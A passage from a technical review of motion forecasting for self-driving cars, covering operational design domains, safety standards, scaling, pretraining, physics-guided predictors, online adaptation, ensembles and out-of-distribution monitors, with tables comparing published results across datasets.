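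Near misses would provide more data, but companies publish few of them. NHTSA's Standing General Order, which led to many of the reports above, requires companies to report crashes. It doesn't cover a case where a car predicts that a cyclist will stop and the cyclist swerves around it instead. The public record also leaves out harmless errors. A car that updates its forecasts for 20 agents ten times a second makes 720,000 forecasts an hour. By comparison, the six recalls in the table are based on fewer than a dozen collisions.

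The companies could calculate forecast errors from their cars' logs, which can contain each forecast and the path the agent then took. They could break these errors down by road type, city and kind of agent, and include cases in which their own car influenced the agent's path. If they published these figures, outsiders could check whether the transfer losses measured on public datasets also occur in deployed cars. The recalls alone show only that certain kinds of forecasting failure are possible.

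### The operational design domain

Companies can start a service before their vehicles can handle every traffic scene, because they can choose where to drive. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to work. Under the federal policy that the NTSB cites, the definition of this domain should include the roads, the area, the range of speeds and environmental conditions such as weather.

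It limits risk by changing how much a car drives in each type of scene:

failures per mile = Σ (share of miles in scene type s) × (failures per mile in scene type s)

Suppose 2% of a car's miles are on roundabouts, where it fails 20 times as often per mile as elsewhere. If the rate elsewhere is 1, the overall rate is 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.38. Choosing routes without roundabouts cuts the overall rate to 1, a 28% reduction, without any change to the predictor.

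In several recalls, companies restricted where or when their cars could drive. After the 2022 collision, Cruise temporarily stopped making left turns across traffic and shrank its service area. Zoox paused all its driverless cars after the 2025 collision, then allowed them back two days later in areas where speeds stay below 40 mph. In 2026, Waymo recalled cars that might drive onto flooded roads. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. The freeway halt is the same kind of restriction on a much larger scale.

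Road restrictions work best when the dangerous scene occurs at a known place or under conditions the company can check in advance. The company can find roundabouts on a map and heavy rain in a weather forecast, but a pickup under tow can appear on any street. Construction zones are only partly predictable. Waymo responded to its first freeway incidents partly by improving its information about planned closures, which can't cover a lane that a crew closes without notice.

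The Tempe crash happened within the limits Uber had set for testing, which allowed speeds of up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads, by day or night, and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. Pedestrians could still cross between junctions under these conditions, and the software was poorly prepared for that. Uber's system would not start outside the mapped routes, but the human operator had to judge the weather. A driverless car has to judge the weather itself, and ideally would also detect scenes that its predictor hasn't learned.

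### What standards and rules ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Most of the forecasts above fit this description, because the software ran as designed but the design was inadequate. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer should reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The angled pickup was an unknown hazardous scenario for Waymo until December 2023, when it became a known one that the company could test.

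UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The argument has to cover prediction, among other functions. The developer also has to define the operational design domain and address what happens when the vehicle leaves it. Developers largely choose their own metrics, so two companies could both comply while measuring their forecasts in different ways.

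The United Nations' Regulation No. 157, for automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, contains a more concrete test. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. For a difference of 10 m/s, this is about 1.2 seconds. The clock starts when the other vehicle's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking, so a car can pass by reacting quickly, without having predicted the cut-in at all. The UN's broader rules for automated driving systems, which its working groups drafted later, rely more on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in use.

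In the United States, much of the oversight comes after a failure. In 2019, the NTSB criticised NHTSA's policy on automated vehicles for giving no way to evaluate a driving system, and noted that some states had written their own testing requirements. NHTSA has since used crash reports and recalls to get specific faults fixed. California can also change a company's permit, as it did in November 2026, which lets it restrict one type of road without stopping the rest of the service.

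None of these standards and rules sets a maximum ADE, miss rate or other threshold for forecast accuracy. A single threshold would be hard to justify, because the same error matters far more in some scenes than in others. A regulator could more usefully ask for results on each scene type in the operational design domain, including how often the predictor gave a very low probability to something that then happened. Such a test would penalize an overconfident forecast like Zoox's, even if the predictor's average error was small.

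## Training one model to work in more kinds of scene

A company can avoid a predictor's weakness on roundabouts by keeping its cars off them. To fix the weakness, developers have tried training on more data, pretraining on several datasets, building road geometry or vehicle physics into the network, and adapting the network to each new place. Most of these remedies lower out-of-domain errors. But researchers have nearly always tested them by moving from one city-driving dataset to another, which is a much smaller change than moving from city streets to a roundabout or a crowd.

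### More data and computing power

Waymo has studied how scale affects forecasting, using far more data than the public datasets contain. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of human driving. Each network used 5 seconds of history to forecast the next 11 seconds for eight agents together.

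These networks build a forecast step by step, choosing each small movement from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses the next word. The training loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the movement that actually followed. For the best network at each computing budget C, the loss closely followed

L(C) = a·Cᵇ + L∞

where b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. Part of it may be the real unpredictability of road users, but Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that limited data and simple inputs also contribute.

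The best number of parameters grew with C to the power 0.63, and the best number of training examples with C to the power 0.44. With ten times the computing power, the best network would therefore be about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best networks were about one-fiftieth the size of language models trained with the same computing power, which makes them easier to run in a car.

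Forecast errors fell with scale, and so did the number of failures when the networks drove a simulated car. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Earlier tests had found only a weak link between forecast error and driving quality. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those tests compared networks of different designs, while their own changed only the scale.

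The study gives separate loss curves for the recording car, other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and all four improved. It has no curves for rare scenes, for separate road types or for a city left out of training. It is strong evidence that scale helps in the kinds of traffic Waymo already records, but it doesn't test how well the model generalises to other kinds.

Some evidence suggests that forecasts of rare manoeuvres improve more slowly as training data grows. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate human drivers on increasing numbers of Waymo scenes, up to about 80,000. They then trained a simple classifier to predict where a nearby vehicle would be a second later from the network's internal numbers, and compared it with the same classifier working from the raw input. As the training set grew, the advantage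 of using the network's internal numbers grew clearly for vehicles going straight but stayed much smaller for vehicles that were turning or reversing.

This evidence is indirect because the network's task was to drive, and it doesn't cover scenes with traffic lights, which Jeon and colleagues had to leave out. But it fits the UniTraj result that pooling three datasets barely reduced the error in the hardest cases. In simulated near-collisions, the network's internal predictions of the other vehicle often came too late, which matters for safety.

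Collecting more data in the same way keeps the mix of scene types the same. If 1 recorded scene in 1,000 is a roundabout, doubling a collection of a million scenes adds 1,000 roundabouts and 999,000 other scenes, and if the collection has no roundabouts, doubling it adds none. Jeon and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones, so which scenes are recorded may matter as much as how many.

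### Pretraining on several datasets

Pretraining gives a network a preliminary task, so that it starts its main training with useful parameters instead of random ones. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *SmartPretrain*, designed a version that works with many kinds of predictor and pools several driving datasets:

1. Choose a scene at random from the pool and cut two stretches from it that don't overlap in time.
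2. Encode each agent's motion in each stretch as a list of numbers.
3. Adjust the encoder so that the two lists for the same agent become more alike, and the lists for different agents less alike.
4. Train a small decoder, along with the encoder, to reconstruct the agents' paths from their lists.

They then fine-tuned the network on the forecasting task. For QCNet, pretraining reduced minFDE by 4.9% and the miss rate by 7.6%. For Forecast-MAE, it reduced minFDE by 4.5% and the miss rate by 10.6%. These gains are in-domain, since fine-tuning and testing used the same dataset.

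In *PPT*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2024) also measured the effect on unfamiliar datasets. They ran nine existing object detectors on raw sensor recordings, linked the detections into tracks with simple software, and pretrained MTR on these tracks. The tracks are noisy, and one car may have several slightly different versions of its path. SmartPretrain, by contrast, keeps only complete tracks for pretraining.

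The table gives brier-minFDE₆ on a dataset the predictor had not trained on. Pretraining and fine-tuning both used only the source dataset.

| MTR trained on → tested on | Without pretraining | With pretraining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → Waymo | 1.54 | 0.99 | −36% |
| Argoverse 2 → Waymo | 0.89 | 0.80 | −10% |
| nuScenes → Argoverse 2 | 1.48 | 1.45 | −2% |
| Waymo → Argoverse 2 | 1.30 | 1.36 | +5% |
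| Waymo → nuScenes | 1.43 | 1.21 | −15% |
| Argoverse 2 → nuScenes | 1.13 | 1.07 | −5% |

The errors are much lower than UniTraj's because this test used the general recordings from Waymo and Argoverse 2 rather than the scenes selected for forecasting.

On average, pretraining reduced out-of-domain error by 11% and in-domain error by 7%. One transfer accounts for much of the out-of-domain gain, and error increased in another. Even with pretraining, imported predictors still had an average error 55% higher than local ones.

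In a separate test that pooled all three datasets, pretraining without maps worked about as well as pretraining with them. Pretraining therefore seems mainly to teach the model how vehicles move and interact, which may help little when the road layout is unfamiliar. Xu, Yin and colleagues used only city datasets, so they didn't test this.

Training on noisy tracks improved forecasts made from imperfect perception data. On Argoverse 2, with inputs from a real detector and tracker, a predictor trained only on automatically generated tracks had a minADE of 0.87 metres, compared with 2.87 metres for one trained on clean labels.

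### Describing motion relative to the lane

A network doesn't need to learn every bend separately if its input and output positions are measured relative to the lane. Each position is given as a distance s along the lane and an offset d from its centre, instead of x and y. A car circling a roundabout at 6 metres per second moves from s = 0 to s = 18 metres in 3 seconds, with d close to zero, and so does a car on a straight street at the same speed. The network forecasts s and d, which are then converted back into a curved path using the map. *Stay on Track*, which did well on artificially bent roads, uses this method.

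Straightening the road also removes information about its shape. Drivers slow down for a tight bend, but lane coordinates don't show the bend, so the network needs the curvature as an extra input. At a junction, the network has to predict which lane a car will follow before it can use the coordinates. The method helps little with road users who don't follow lanes, and it doesn't remove differences in speed or in drivers' willingness to yield.

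### Building in vehicle physics

Another approach relies on the fact that cars obey the same physics everywhere. The usual model treats a car as a bicycle with one front and one rear wheel. If the car is at (x, y) with heading θ, speed v, steering angle δ, acceleration a and a distance L between its axles, then

- rate of change of x = v cos θ
- rate of change of y = v sin θ
- rate of change of θ = v tan δ / L
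- rate of change of v = a

A car with L = 2.7 metres and its front wheels turned by 5 degrees follows a circle with a radius of about 31 metres in both Boston and Singapore. A forecast that obeys these equations can't show the car sliding sideways or turning on the spot.

*A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* uses them in a predictor called PCM. Six small networks, one for each mode, output the rates of change of heading and speed, and a numerical solver converts these into a path. A decoder then combines the paths with information about the scene to produce the final forecasts. Because the decoder can change the paths, the forecasts are informed by the physics but may not obey it.

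PCM is also designed to ignore local details of the map. It splits the numbers that describe the map into two halves. During training, it makes one forecast with both halves and another with random noise in place of the second half, and it is penalized for differences between the two forecasts. This teaches the decoder to rely on the first half, while local details, such as lane widths, are meant to end up in the second. In one of the two tests, however, all the training scenes came from Pittsburgh, so the data contained no information about which details differ between cities.

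The table compares PCM with eight other predictors on datasets none of them had trained on. Forecasts run 6 seconds ahead, and minFDE₆ is in metres. APE chooses between a network's forecast and a simple rule's.

| Predictor | nuPlan → nuScenes: minFDE₆ | Miss rate | Waymo → nuPlan: minFDE₆ | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCM | 2.21 | 40% | 1.95 | 32% |
| Wayformer | 2.62 | 47% | 2.03 | 32% |
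| Forecast-MAE | 2.67 | 60% | 2.53 | 41% |
| G2LTraj | 2.75 | 47% | 2.32 | 39% |
| AutoBot | 2.78 | 47% | 2.31 | 34% |
| MTR | 3.24 | 60% | 2.13 | 39% |
| RMP | 3.46 | 65% | 2.83 | 42% |
| SMART | 3.59 | 70% | 4.08 | 49% |
| APE | 9.21 | 89% | 8.37 | 77% |

When the models were trained on about 35,000 scenes from Pittsburgh and tested on nuScenes, PCM's error was 16% lower than Wayformer's. It was only 4% lower when they were trained on about 49,000 scenes from Waymo's six cities and tested on nuPlan. The training sets were similar in size, but Waymo's was more varied, which may be why PCM's built-in structure helped less. The difference in test sets could also explain the gap.

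Removing the physics raised PCM's minADE₆ on nuScenes from 0.85 to 1.01 metres. Removing the map mechanism instead raised it to 1.03 metres, and removing both raised it to 1.48. An ordinary Wayformer had an error of 1.04 metres on the same test, so the two additions partly make up for a weak starting design. The paper also gives PCM's error as 0.90 metres in its main comparison and doesn't explain the difference.

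The paper reports no in-domain scores, so we can't calculate how much accuracy PCM lost when tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on. All three datasets show city driving, and the experiments don't cover highways or roundabouts, though the bicycle model should suit cars there just as well. The bicycle model is wrong for pedestrians, because they can turn on the spot.

### From Argoverse 2 to Argoverse 1

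MoCAR, from October 2026, is designed to make learned movements reusable. It cuts each path into 1.5-second pieces, describes each piece relative to the position and heading at its end, and compresses it into 24 numbers. A gentle left turn therefore gets similar numbers wherever it happens. To make a forecast, MoCAR predicts the numbers for the next piece, decodes them, updates the nearby lanes and agents for the new endpoint, and continues from there.

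Xu, Cheng and Sester trained MoCAR on Argoverse 2 and tested it on Argoverse 1 without further training, alongside three other predictors. The errors are in metres, for forecasts of 6 seconds on Argoverse 2 and 3 seconds on Argoverse 1.

| Predictor | Argoverse 2, minFDE₆ | Argoverse 1, minFDE₆ | Argoverse 1, minFDE₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCAR | 1.17 | 1.24 | 5.14 |
| QCNet | 1.29 | 1.55 | 5.60 |
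| DONUT | 1.16 | 1.58 | 5.05 |
| DeMo | 1.17 | 2.03 | 5.70 |

When trained and tested on Argoverse 2, MoCAR and DeMo had the same error, but when the same models were tested on Argoverse 1, DeMo's error was 64% higher than MoCAR's. Compared with versions trained on Argoverse 1, MoCAR's error was 36% higher and DeMo's was 126% higher. MoCAR's advantage depends on having six forecasts, though, and with only one, DONUT did slightly better.

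This is a mild test of new traffic, because Argoverse 1 comes from Miami and Pittsburgh, two of the six cities in Argoverse 2, and both datasets use recordings from cars at ten positions per second. The datasets differ mainly in format. Argoverse 1 has 2 seconds of history instead of 5 and doesn't include speeds or headings, so Xu, Cheng and Sester had to calculate these from noisy positions. *TaPD* showed that a short history alone can make a network trained on long ones much less accurate, so much of MoCAR's lead may come from handling the format better.

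A version that described each piece relative to its start instead of its end had almost the same error on Argoverse 1 (1.25 metres), so using the end can't be the main reason for the lead. Adding small random errors to positions during training cut the error slightly, from 1.27 to 1.24 metres.

### Fine-tuning in a new place

Fine-tuning is the most dependable remedy in these trials when local data is available. Fine-tuning MoCAR on the main agent and the recording car for ten passes through Argoverse 1's training data reduced its minFDE₆ from 1.24 to 0.92 metres, compared with 0.91 for a version trained on Argoverse 1 from scratch. Fine-tuning on every agent instead gave 1.03.

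Fine-tuning is also one of the few remedies that researchers have tested on a new road type. In Schumann and colleagues' roundabout test, it worked well for three of the four predictors.

A developer may not need labelled data to train a forecaster for a new city. Xu, Yin and colleagues trained MTR only on tracks that perception software had produced from the test dataset's own training recordings. On nuScenes, this version had a minADE₆ of 0.36 metres, compared with 0.56 for a version trained on labelled data from Argoverse 2, 0.63 for one trained on labelled data from Waymo, and 0.33 for one trained on nuScenes's own labels. A developer could therefore record drives through a new city and train on the tracks its perception software produces. This depends on the detectors working there, and they might need local labels in a city full of unfamiliar vehicles.

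The main risk is that the network loses earlier skills. Westny and colleagues found that this loss tends to be worse when the old and new datasets differ more. *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting* (Schischka, Gosala and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a camera-based network learned to detect and forecast one class of road user after another. When each stage had labels only for the new class, the network's final score for cars was zero, compared with 45.9% for a network trained on all classes together. Later images still contained cars, but these were unlabelled, so the training taught the network to ignore them. Fine-tuning on a new city wouldn't normally do that, because the cars there would be labelled.

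Developers commonly limit the loss by using the old network to label familiar objects in the new data, or by mixing some of the old recordings into the new training data. Schischka and colleagues do both, and choose old recordings with many moving objects. For a predictor trained first on city streets and then on highways, the equivalent would be to keep some recordings of junctions and crosswalks in the training data.

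### Updating the model while driving

A car can also adapt without a separate training stage, because every forecast eventually gets a correct answer:

1. The predictor makes a forecast, and the car stores it with its inputs.
2. The car keeps tracking the agent until the horizon has passed.
3. It compares the forecast with the path the agent took and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error.
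4. It uses the adjusted network for its next forecasts.

*T4P* (2024) combines this with a second task, in which the network fills in hidden parts of a scene. It also stores a separate set of learned numbers for each agent, so the forecasts can adjust to an individual driver. The table compares its ADE for a single forecast, in metres, with those of two earlier methods, TENT and MEK.

| Trained on → tested on | No adaptation | TENT | MEK | T4P |
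|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION → nuScenes, 3 seconds | 3.03 | 1.73 | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| nuScenes → Lyft Level 5, 6 seconds | 2.55 | 2.47 | 2.41 | 1.92 |

T4P reduced the error by 59% in one transfer and 25% in the other. The transfer from INTERACTION to nuScenes is a broader test than most in this field because it changes the mix of road types as well as the place. INTERACTION consists of drone recordings of intersections, roundabouts and merges, while nuScenes covers ordinary city streets. But a robotaxi company would learn more from a transfer in the opposite direction. The simpler methods also removed much of the error in the transfer from INTERACTION to nuScenes, so some of that error may have come from an easily corrected mismatch between the datasets.

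The delay before each correction is a problem for scene types that a car passes through quickly. At 6 metres per second, a car takes about 8 seconds to drive halfway round a roundabout with a radius of 15 metres. A 6-second forecast made at the entrance can't be fully checked until the car is about to leave. The network could learn sooner from the first second or two of each forecast, but those early positions are the easiest to predict.

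Updating is better suited to a predictor that stays in one place. In *Adaptive Human Trajectory Prediction via Latent Corridors* (2023), the predictor adapts to a location using the first part of a recording that lasts between 45 seconds and 5 minutes, then forecasts how pedestrians move in the rest.

A network that changes during a trip is also hard to certify. The company tests one set of parameters before release, but an hour into a trip the car is using a different set. If the tracker confuses two pedestrians, the network may learn from a path that nobody took. Adapting to long stretches of highway could also gradually make its forecasts at crosswalks worse. Restoring the tested parameters at the start of each trip would limit both problems, but the car would have to adapt again on every trip.

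## Combining several models and detecting unfamiliar scenes

A driving system can run several predictors and average their forecasts, or choose the one that seems most reliable for the current scene. It can also check for scenes in which no predictor is reliable, and drive more cautiously there.

### Averaging forecasts

Averaging helps when predictors make different mistakes. If one forecast ends 4 metres too far along the road and another ends 2 metres too short, their average is only 1 metre too far. Thuremella and colleagues combined AutoBot, Wayformer and MTR without retraining any of them:

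1. Take each predictor's most likely path and the probability it assigns to that path.
2. Divide each probability by the sum of the three, so that the resulting weights add up to 1.
3. Multiply each path by its weight and add the results.

For example, probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 give weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the three paths end 40, 48 and 52 metres ahead, the combined path ends 45 metres ahead.

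The table gives FDE in metres for a single forecast. The hardest 1% are the cases where that row's predictor had its largest errors.

| Predictor | nuScenes, all | nuScenes, hardest 1% | Argoverse 2, all | Argoverse 2, hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 8.08 | 38.22 | 6.27 | 36.85 |
| Wayformer | 6.77 | 36.58 | 6.36 | 38.31 |
| MTR | 6.59 | 35.30 | 4.75 | 34.66 |
| Weighted average | 5.91 | 30.30 | 4.69 | 30.86 |

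Thuremella and colleagues' ensemble reduced overall FDE by 10% on nuScenes but only 1% on Argoverse 2, compared with its best single model. In the hardest 1% of cases, FDE fell by 14% on nuScenes and 11% on Argoverse 2. The paper reports a gain of about 10% on both datasets, but on Argoverse 2 a gain of that size appeared only in the hardest cases.

The predictors tended to fail in different cases. Only 15% to 18% of each predictor's hardest tenth, the cases where its errors were largest, was also in the hardest tenth of both others. In MTR's hardest tenth on nuScenes, MTR had an FDE of 20.85 metres and AutoBot had 13.91, although AutoBot is less accurate overall. Part of that difference is a selection effect, because the cases with MTR's largest errors include some where it was unlucky, such as when it gave a turn a 45% chance and the car turned.

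Averaging fails when the predictors forecast different manoeuvres. If one forecasts that a car will go straight on and another that it will turn right, the average may run across the corner, where no car would drive. Thuremella and colleagues therefore attach a confidence to the combined forecast, 1 / (1 + det Σ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the three predicted positions. Widely scattered positions usually give a low confidence, but the determinant is zero whenever the three positions lie on one line. If all three predictors forecast that the car will go straight on but place it 20, 40 and 60 metres ahead, the confidence is 1, the highest possible, even though the predicted speeds differ greatly.

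A system can avoid blending manoeuvres by pooling the predictors' modes and keeping a few of them. Distelzweig, Kosman and colleagues (2024) found in *Motion Forecasting via Model-Based Risk Minimization* that keeping the most probable modes can make forecasts worse as more networks are added to the pool. Suppose each of three networks assigns a 60% chance to going straight on, split equally among three similar paths, and a 40% chance to turning, split equally among four. Each straight path then has a probability of 0.2 and each turning path 0.1, so the five most probable paths in the pool all go straight on.

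Their alternative rule treats every pooled path as a possible future, weighted by its probability, and searches for the small set of paths with the lowest expected minADE. In the example, the set would normally include a turn, because leaving it out would cause a large error 40% of the time. With this rule, adding networks improved the forecasts on nuScenes.

Both studies tested on familiar kinds of traffic. Networks trained on the same recordings may all lack examples of a new road type, so their forecasts there can be wrong in the same direction, and averaging can't correct a shared error. Combining models also takes longer. Thuremella and colleagues needed 101 milliseconds per example to run the three predictors one after another, compared with 64 for MTR alone.

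### Choosing between a network and a simple rule

A selector uses one predictor's forecast unchanged. *Multi-Predictor Fusion* (2023) switched between Trajectron++ and a predictor based on traffic rules. Running the two predictors took about 87 milliseconds in total, and combining them took 0.013 milliseconds.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, paired MTR with the constant-velocity baseline. A separate network, the router, scores both forecasts, and the system uses the one with the higher score. They collected forecasts from throughout MTR's training, including the poor early ones, and compared each with the constant-velocity forecast for the same scene. They then trained the router to give the more accurate forecast the higher score. The router therefore learned from many bad forecasts, but only in scenes from the training dataset.

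The table gives minFDE in metres on datasets that MTR had not trained on, except in the last row. The router based on disagreement runs three copies of MTR and switches to constant velocity when their forecasts differ by more than a set amount.

| Method | Waymo → Argoverse | Argoverse → Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 12.88 | 9.79 |
| Constant velocity | 8.04 | 16.64 |
| Learned router | 7.14 | 8.38 |
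| Router based on disagreement | 9.98 | 14.97 |
| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.84 | 1.53 |

Constant velocity had lower errors than MTR in one direction and higher errors in the other, and the learned router had lower errors than both each time. The router's errors were still five to nine times those of a local MTR, because it only selects among the forecasts it receives and can't produce a better one.

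MTR's error here is suspiciously large, at 15 times as high. In UniTraj, training MTR on Waymo instead of Argoverse 2 raised its error on Argoverse 2 by 75%. A mismatch in how the datasets were prepared may explain much of the larger increase here. Such a mismatch would hardly affect the constant-velocity baseline, so switching to that baseline may help less when the data are well matched.

On familiar data, the router made forecasts slightly worse than MTR's because it sometimes switched unnecessarily. Adaptive Prediction Ensemble, listed as APE in the comparison with PCM, did far worse there, with almost three times MTR's error on nuScenes. If that version also included MTR, it could have matched MTR by never switching, so its router probably switched to constant velocity much too often.

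### The oracle bound

An oracle is an imaginary selector that knows the true future and always picks the forecast with the smallest error. Its average error is a lower bound for any selector that uses the same predictors. Researchers can then measure how much of the possible gain a real selector achieves:

share of the oracle gain = (error of the best single predictor − error of the selector) / (error of the best single predictor − error of the oracle)

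*Dynamic Model Selection for Trajectory Prediction via Pairwise Ranking and Meta-Features* (Lu, 2025) applied this to 1,287 samples from nuPlan-mini, a small part of nuPlan, to forecast the recording car's own path over 4 seconds. The best of the three predictors, GameFormer, had an FDE of 2.835 metres. A network trained on difficult scenes had an FDE of 7.066 metres, and a small recurrent network with a Kalman filter had 8.117. The selector had an FDE of 2.567 metres and the oracle 2.371. The selector therefore reduced GameFormer's error by 0.268 metres, which is 57.8% of the oracle's 0.464-metre reduction.

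The two weaker predictors were still useful because they were sometimes better than GameFormer. The selector used GameFormer in 68.7% of cases, the network for difficult scenes in 25.3% and the recurrent network in 6.0%.

A real selector should not be expected to reach 100%, because an oracle also benefits from luck. Suppose two predictors each have an error of either 1 or 5 metres, with equal probability and independently of each other. Each predictor averages 3 metres, but the oracle averages 2 because both errors are 5 metres only a quarter of the time. If nothing in the scene or the forecasts indicates which predictor will be more accurate, every real selector will average 3 metres.

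### Signals from the model and from the scene

Lu's selector uses 36 numbers for each case. Some describe the scene, such as the number of neighbours and their speeds. The others come from testing the predictors themselves:

- Uncertainty: run a predictor eight times with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off, and measure how much its forecasts vary.
- Stability: add small errors to the input history and measure how far the forecast moves.
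- Physical plausibility: count how often the forecast requires an extreme acceleration or an impossibly tight turn.

| Information | Method | Share of the oracle gain |
|---|---|---|
| Scene geometry | Classify which predictor is best | 2.1% |
| Including signals from the predictors | Estimate each predictor's error | −2.5% |
| Including signals from the predictors | Classify which predictor is best | 41.8% |
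| Including signals from the predictors | Rank the predictors in pairs | 49.6% |
| As above, with a language model | Override some choices | 57.8% |

The first and third rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same method with different information. Scene geometry mainly indicates how hard a case is, and a crowded junction is hard for all three predictors. Choosing between them requires evidence about which will be more accurate. If a small change to the input moves one predictor's forecast by 5 metres and another's by half a metre, that difference helps indicate which to choose.

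Ranking probably worked better than estimating errors because a few very large errors dominate the estimates, while ranking depends only on which error is smaller. The language model received text descriptions of 34% of the scenes and could override the ranking. Lu notes that the language model could take seconds to respond in a moving car, which is too long for a 4-second forecast.

These results need some caution because Lu's figures are inconsistent. The discussion gives 27.0% for the ranking method instead of 49.6%, apparently taking the figure from an earlier test with two predictors. Lu also reports that on 99 high-risk scenes where GameFormer failed badly, FDE fell by an average of at least 8.5 metres in every category. A gain of 8.5 metres on 99 of the 1,287 samples would lower the overall error by 0.65 metres, but even perfect selection would reportedly lower it by only 0.464 metres.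 The two sets of results therefore can't both describe the same samples scored in the same way.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SceneSelect*, report that scene features alone can be enough to choose a predictor for pedestrians and basketball players. They sorted cases into five groups by speed, crowding and interaction, then used the predictor with the lowest error in each group. A classifier assigned 84.2% of cases to the right group. Using three groups raised its accuracy to 91.2% but made the forecasts worse, because each group mixed cases that suited different predictors. With ten groups, its accuracy fell to 72.4% and the forecasts also got worse.

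The evidence for SceneSelect is weaker than it looks. As Wang and colleagues describe the method, they used test samples to choose the best predictor for each group, which would give the selector an unfair advantage. The paper is also inconsistent about the ADE on ETH/UCY, which is 0.36 metres in the text but 0.79 metres in the table. The best single predictor in that table has an ADE of 0.81 metres, so by those figures selection reduced the error by only 2 centimetres.

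### Changing the weights while driving

A system can also learn which predictor to trust from their recent errors. Tong, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors*, combined three networks, trained in Boston, Singapore and Las Vegas. The method repeats three steps:

1. Combine the predictors' probability distributions, using the current weights.
2. When the agent's next position is known, calculate how much probability each predictor had assigned to it.
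3. Raise the weights of predictors that have done better than the mixture, and lower the others.

In Pittsburgh, which was new to all three networks, almost all the weight moved to the Boston network. The mixture did better than any single network and nearly as well as a network trained in Pittsburgh. When Tong and colleagues added a rule-based predictor and switched to the Lyft dataset, the networks did poorly and most of the weight went to that predictor. The method doesn't need a label for the city or the scene type.

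The method is quick because it judges each forecast by its first step, but a predictor can forecast the next fraction of a second correctly and still miss the turn that follows. For a trip through several cities, the method also reduces the influence of old results by 0.01% per step, so they lose half their influence after about 6,900 steps, or more than 11 minutes at ten steps per second. This slow decay suits a change of city better than a roundabout, which the car leaves within seconds.

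### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

If every available predictor is unreliable, the system should ideally detect this before acting on a bad forecast. Disagreement between several networks is one possible sign, but Li and colleagues' router based on disagreement did worse than constant velocity in one direction and worse than MTR in the other. They attribute this to noisy uncertainty estimates. Networks with the same design and training data can also agree on a wrong forecast.

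Another option is to measure how far a scene lies from the training data. An encoder turns the scene into a list of numbers z, and the system compares it with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training scenes:

distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to differences in directions where the training scenes varied little. The distance can be computed before the car acts, but it measures unfamiliarity rather than error. An empty, straight road in a new country may be far from the training data and still be easy to forecast. Concept shift causes the opposite problem, in which the input looks familiar but the forecast is wrong.

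Monitoring recent errors can detect both problems, though only after some forecasts have gone wrong. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, do this as follows:

1. On familiar traffic, record pairs of consecutive forecast errors. The pairs show both how large the errors are and how they change from one moment to the next.
2. While driving, collect the errors in blocks of 50 and calculate a distance D between the pairs in each block and the familiar pairs.
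3. After each block, update a running score: W = max(0, previous W + D − ζ), where ζ allows for ordinary variation.
4. Raise an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b.

Suppose ζ is 0.05 and b is 0.25. If D is usually 0.04, W stays at zero. If traffic changes and D rises to 0.15, W grows by 0.10 per block and the alarm comes after the third block. nuScenes labels two positions per second, and at that rate each block takes 25 seconds. The car also has to wait for each forecast's horizon to pass before it can calculate the full error.

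A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measures this trade-off by the detection delay and the mean time to a false alarm, which is the reciprocal of the false-alarm rate. A system that checks once a second and gives a false alarm in 1% of checks runs for an average of 100 seconds before a false alarm. Guo and Su's theory is encouraging because the guaranteed time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold b, while the bound on the delay grows only in proportion to it.

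The table shows how often normal traffic set off a false alarm when the threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the shifted cases.

| Method | Highway (NGSIM) | Mixed urban (nuScenes) | Unstructured urban (ApolloScape) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Su | 24% | 31% | 39% |
| Earlier multi-mode method | 36% | 43% | 51% |
| Best method that judges each error separately | 57% | 65% | 73% |

False alarms were most common in unstructured traffic, where a reliable warning would be especially useful. Errors there jump between low and high levels even when nothing unusual is happening, so a sudden large error is weaker evidence of a new kind of scene than it is on highways. Guo and Su estimate the chance of a jump at 15% to 32% per step on highways and around 90% at roundabouts without signals and in places full of pedestrians.

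Even at the highway false-alarm rate, the monitor would be hard to use if unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 stretches of driving are unfamiliar. The monitor would catch 95 of them but also give false alarms on 2,376 (24%) of the other 9,900. About one alarm in 26 would be correct, or about one in 42 at the rate for unstructured traffic.

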